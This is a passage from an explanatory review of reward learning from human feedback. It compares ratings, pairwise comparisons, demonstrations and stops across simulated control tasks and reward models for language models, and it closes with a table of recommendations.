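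The result favours R4 as a complete method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings, because the methods also differed in how they chose clips and when they asked about them. In a separate test, R4 did about as well in two of three tasks without its own methods for choosing clips and timing questions, so these features probably don't explain the whole advantage. A larger concern is that the simulated ratings were always correct, whereas people make errors.

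### Why a close match to the true reward isn't enough

Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how similar a learned reward was to the true one and how well the trained agents performed, so the kind of feedback that gives the most similar reward may not produce the best agent. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance even though the correlation was lower, especially with demonstrations.

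The robot with the flowerbed shows how both can happen. Subtracting 2 from the reward for entering each square gives a reward that still correlates perfectly with the true one across the moves between squares, because correlation ignores added constants, but it keeps the robot at S. The advantages under the best policy have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true rewards across the same moves, because potential shaping lowers the correlation, but a robot that maximises the advantages takes the path.

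Baur and colleagues used the EPIC distance, which is unaffected by potential shaping. It runs from 0 to 1, and a distance of about 0.71 means that two rewards are uncorrelated once the effects of shaping are removed. Their program learned from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together in three small grid worlds. The distance was 0.481 in the world with a cliff, 0.520 in the one with traps, and 0.383 in the one where rewards were rare.

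These distances are large, given that the agents trained on the same rewards scored 100, 95.3 and 100, where 0 means acting at random and 100 means matching an agent trained on the true reward. In the cliff world, a distance of 0.481 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54. The learned reward produced the right behaviour on that map, even though much of the reward was wrong.

In the world with rare rewards, another combination of feedback had a slightly smaller EPIC distance, 0.380, but scored only 82.3. Adding a constant to a reward also doesn't change its EPIC distance, so the reward that keeps the robot at S would be at distance zero from the true one. An engineer who wants a particular behaviour therefore has to test the trained agent as well as the reward.

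### Rare rewards and dangerous states

Baur and colleagues tested the four kinds of feedback alone and in combination. Besides the grid worlds, they used three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A program simulated all the answers, and their number varied by task.

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Stops |
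|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grid world | 64 | 64 | 1 | 256 |
| CartPole and Acrobot | 256 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 256 | 32 | 256 |

Used alone, demonstrations did best where rewards were sparse. They scored 95.0 in the grid world with rare rewards and 115.7 in LunarLander, where the agent outperformed one trained on the true reward. When rewards are rare, two random clips often tie, but a demonstration can show a whole route to the goal.

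Ratings scored 100 in CartPole, the best result there for a single kind of feedback, but all the single kinds and combinations scored above 92. The top score isn't strong evidence that ratings suit control tasks, because CartPole's true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. A program that learned only that every step is worth the same positive amount would still train the agent to balance the pole.

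Comparisons did relatively poorly alone, partly because the simulated person was unreliable. This person compares the average reward per step, with $\beta = 5$. If the returns of two 10-step clips differ by 1, their averages differ by 0.1, and the person picks the better clip with probability

$$F(5 \times 0.1) = 0.62$$

For the 32-step clips in the control tasks, the person chooses correctly only 54% of the time given the same difference in return. The four kinds might have ranked differently with a more careful person or many more comparisons.

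The program models stops differently from Jeon and colleagues. In Baur and colleagues' model, a person becomes more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate. If the agent hasn't been stopped before step $t$, the probability of a stop at that step is

$$h_t = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} \rho^{\,t-i}\,\Delta_i\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the regret of the action at step $i$, $\lambda$ sets how strict the person is, and $\rho$ sets how slowly the influence of earlier mistakes fades. With $\lambda = 1$, the person has a 63% chance of stopping the robot when it steps into the flowerbed, an action with a regret of 1, and never stops it on the path. Under Jeon and colleagues' model, a person who makes no errors would let it continue through the flowerbed. A stop can therefore mean either that the robot's behavior is worse than doing nothing or that the robot could have done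 better, and the program has to be built around one of these meanings.

Stops mainly showed the program which regions to avoid, with little information about where to go. They worked better combined with other feedback than alone. In the grid world with rare rewards, adding them to demonstrations raised the score from 95.0 to 100.0, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Ratings in the grid worlds, by contrast, reliably identified the goal but gave limited information about the area around it.

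### Is it better to combine several kinds?

Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best score in four of the six tasks. The exceptions were Acrobot and LunarLander. But the combination used more answers than any single kind, so the extra data alone could explain its high scores.

Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every combination had the same total number of answers, 256 for LunarLander and 64 for each of the other tasks. In the grid worlds, using all the answers for one informative kind of feedback often worked better than dividing them among four kinds. Combinations did well in the control tasks, although demonstrations alone scored highest in LunarLander, with 115.7 against 112.4 for the best combination.

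This test has two limitations. It divided the budget using an automated search that tried 125 to 200 settings and measured how well the resulting agents did under the true reward. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't run this search. The test also counts a demonstration as one answer, however long it would take a person to give.

Results also depend on how a program combines the answers. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of their six kinds of feedback and averaged the predictions. The average matched the best single kind in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it did no better than a typical single kind. Baur and colleagues fit one reward to all the answers at once, using a formula for how people give each kind of answer. In the grid world with the cliff, this scored 100, while averaging separately trained models scored 54.9.

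### Changed environments and unreliable answers

To test whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes, Baur and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and trained new agents under different conditions. They made actions in two of the grid worlds less reliable, changed the relative lengths of the pendulum's two parts in Acrobot, and added wind and stronger gravity in LunarLander. They also tested an agent that had learned to copy the demonstrated actions without learning a reward.

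In the grid worlds and Acrobot, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback worked better when conditions changed than rewards learned from one kind, and better than copying. In LunarLander, copying failed badly in strong wind and gravity, while rewards learned from all four kinds or from demonstrations alone did much better. An agent with a learned reward can find new actions that suit the new conditions, but an agent that only copies can't tell which new actions are good.

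These changes are a fairly easy test, because they mostly affect how often each outcome follows an action and leave the goal where it was. The experiment doesn't test changes like closing the robot's goal, which made the flat reward fail.

The researchers also made the simulated people much less reliable than the program assumed. For example, comparisons became almost random while the program still treated them as fairly careful. When only comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the combination kept at least 90% of its original score in the grid worlds. With a single kind of feedback, corruption could reduce the score to a tenth of the original.

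Bad demonstrations lowered the score more. The combination kept only 38% of its score in the world with the cliff, 50% in the one with rare rewards and 77% in the one with traps. Corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once gave similar results in the first two worlds. The program modeled the demonstrator as an expert who almost always chose the best action, so it treated each step of a nearly random walk as a deliberate choice. A project that uses demonstrations therefore needs to check the demonstrators' skill, even if it also collects other feedback.

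Metz and colleagues found that random errors affected the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from putting too much weight on small differences. Their simulated errors mostly reverse comparisons between similar clips, so the experiment may underestimate the harm from misclicks or misunderstandings, which can also affect easy comparisons.

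### How people cope with ratings and comparisons

Simulated raters can't show which questions people find easier. White and colleagues tested this with 20 people who had no experience with the tasks. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to move forward, and six taught a hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of 1 to 2 seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between two such clips, in random order.

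People gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences per minute, so a rating took about 4.3 seconds and a preference about 6.9. Both questions had two possible answers, so ratings could supply up to 14 bits per minute and preferences up to 8.7. The difference in time was greatest for the cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

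The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. Unlike most comparisons in this section, this one gave both formats the same amount of human time. But the groups were small, and one participant's ratings produced a cheetah agent that performed very poorly. Among the three most successful participants in each task, ratings led to clearly better results than preferences, but selecting people by their results makes that finding less convincing. The researchers judged the backflip videos themselves and thought the best agent trained on ratings did the backflip better.

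Participants found giving preferences more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and felt less successful at it. Yet they liked both methods equally. One participant liked giving preferences more because it was more challenging.

The study used only two rating classes, so it doesn't show whether people would be as fast or as consistent with a finer scale. In a small test with the cheetah, one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight classes, and those with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight. Having too many classes makes it hard to remember what each one means.

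*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested R4 with eight people, who rated 100 clips for one or both of two simulated robots and chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12. Some people put only one clip in certain classes, and many gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still produced significantly better agents than White and colleagues' method, and did only slightly worse with these ratings than with simulated ones. Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody compared clips, so the study does not show whether rating was easier than comparing.

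Ratings may not save time on other material. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that detailed scores for text usually take more work than preferences and need precise instructions. A person can tell at a glance whether a cheetah is running well, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had to make many separate judgments to score one answer, and they were faster at comparing answers.

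### Ratings and preferences for language models

A fair test for language models needs people to rate and compare the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Usually three to five people judged each pair.

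The researchers trained reward models on these answers, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested how often each one picked the better of two responses in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with mathematics given extra weight in the reasoning score.

| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
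|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings beat plain preferences by 1.5 points overall, but including the strength of the preferences reduced the gap to 0.3. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because plain preferences don't record how much better one response is than the other. Ratings did better than plain preferences on difficult chat and safety, but worse on reasoning.

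The way a program uses the stated strength also matters. Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let $d$ be the predicted difference in reward. The researchers compared two measures of misfit:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -m \log F(d), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log F(d - m)$$

The weighted version counts a strong preference as several identical answers, while the margin version requires a larger difference in reward. If $d = 1$ and the annotators said "much better", the weighted misfit is 0.94 and the margin misfit is 2.13. The margin version scored 91.5 overall, no better than ignoring strength. Unlike the weighted version, it assumes that each step on the scale corresponds to a fixed difference in reward.

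Training a model on ratings and then on weighted preferences scored 93.7, the best result among the simple combinations. A further adjustment raised this to 94.1. Preferences capture differences that ratings miss because a five-point scale is coarse. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

This is strong evidence that ratings can compete with preferences when the data match, but the test doesn't fully separate the two formats. Annotators rated both responses before choosing between them, so their ratings could have influenced their preferences. The preference data also excludes the 10% of tasks with the most disagreement and another 22% with no clear overall preference. The differences between the best methods are small, and RewardBench measures how well a model chooses between responses, not how well it guides a language model's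 training.

Ratings may also have an advantage when prompts differ. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that ratings use the same scale for every prompt, whereas rewards learned from preferences within each prompt aren't comparable across prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts could also make rewards comparable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. The preferences came from an existing reward model, so it's unclear how well people could make such comparisons, for example between a poem and a program.

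Newer methods often convert one format into the other. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only preferences to train a model that scores single responses, because ratings are expensive to collect. Training improved the starting models by an average of 8.7% on two benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether real ratings would have worked better.

Preferences can also help when nearly all items get the same score. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a language model to judge training documents. In carefully selected collections, individual scores bunch together, so the model compares documents in pairs instead, and each document appears in seven comparisons. The method fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and divides the results into five quality levels. These rating-like labels show only how good a document is relative to the rest of its collection.

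### Matching the query to the task

The evidence is strongest for qualities that people find hard to score, because several studies had people both rate and compare the same material. For control tasks, most of the evidence comes from simulated answers. No experiment in this section had the same people rate single states and compare trajectories in the same control task, so the choice between those two queries depends on indirect evidence.

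The theory of segment feedback and the 2017 tests of clips and single frames are directly relevant to long runs, so this case relies less on new simulations. The experiments by Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues used only short segments, so they don't show what happens when segment length changes.

The recommendations below combine these results with those from earlier sections.

| Task feature | Suitable query | Reason | Strength of evidence |
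|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards are rare | A few good demonstrations, then comparisons or stops | A demonstration can reach the goal, while random clips often show only failure | Moderate, from simulated answers; poor demonstrations do serious damage |
| Some states are dangerous | Ratings of states near the danger, or stops | These answers point to the danger, while random pairs may not include it | Moderate; contractors successfully rated moments in a 3D world, but the tests of stops were simulated |
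| Locomotion with reward at every step | Quick ratings or comparisons of short clips | Short clips already show good and bad movement | Moderate; many simulations and one study of 20 people, with no consistent winner |
| Runs are long | Segments long enough to understand but short enough to locate mistakes | Shorter spans make credit assignment easier, while very short ones lose context | Strong theory under assumed answer formulas, but limited human evidence on the best length |
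| Quality is hard to score | Comparisons, with strength if possible, and some ratings to fix the scale | People don't need to keep a scale steady, but ratings can link separate groups | Fairly strong for human agreement and accuracy; weaker for the behaviour of trained agents |
| The environment will change | Several kinds of feedback, preferably from different environments | Each source can rule out wrong rewards that fit the others | Strong theory for ideal answers; the tests of trained agents used simulated answers |
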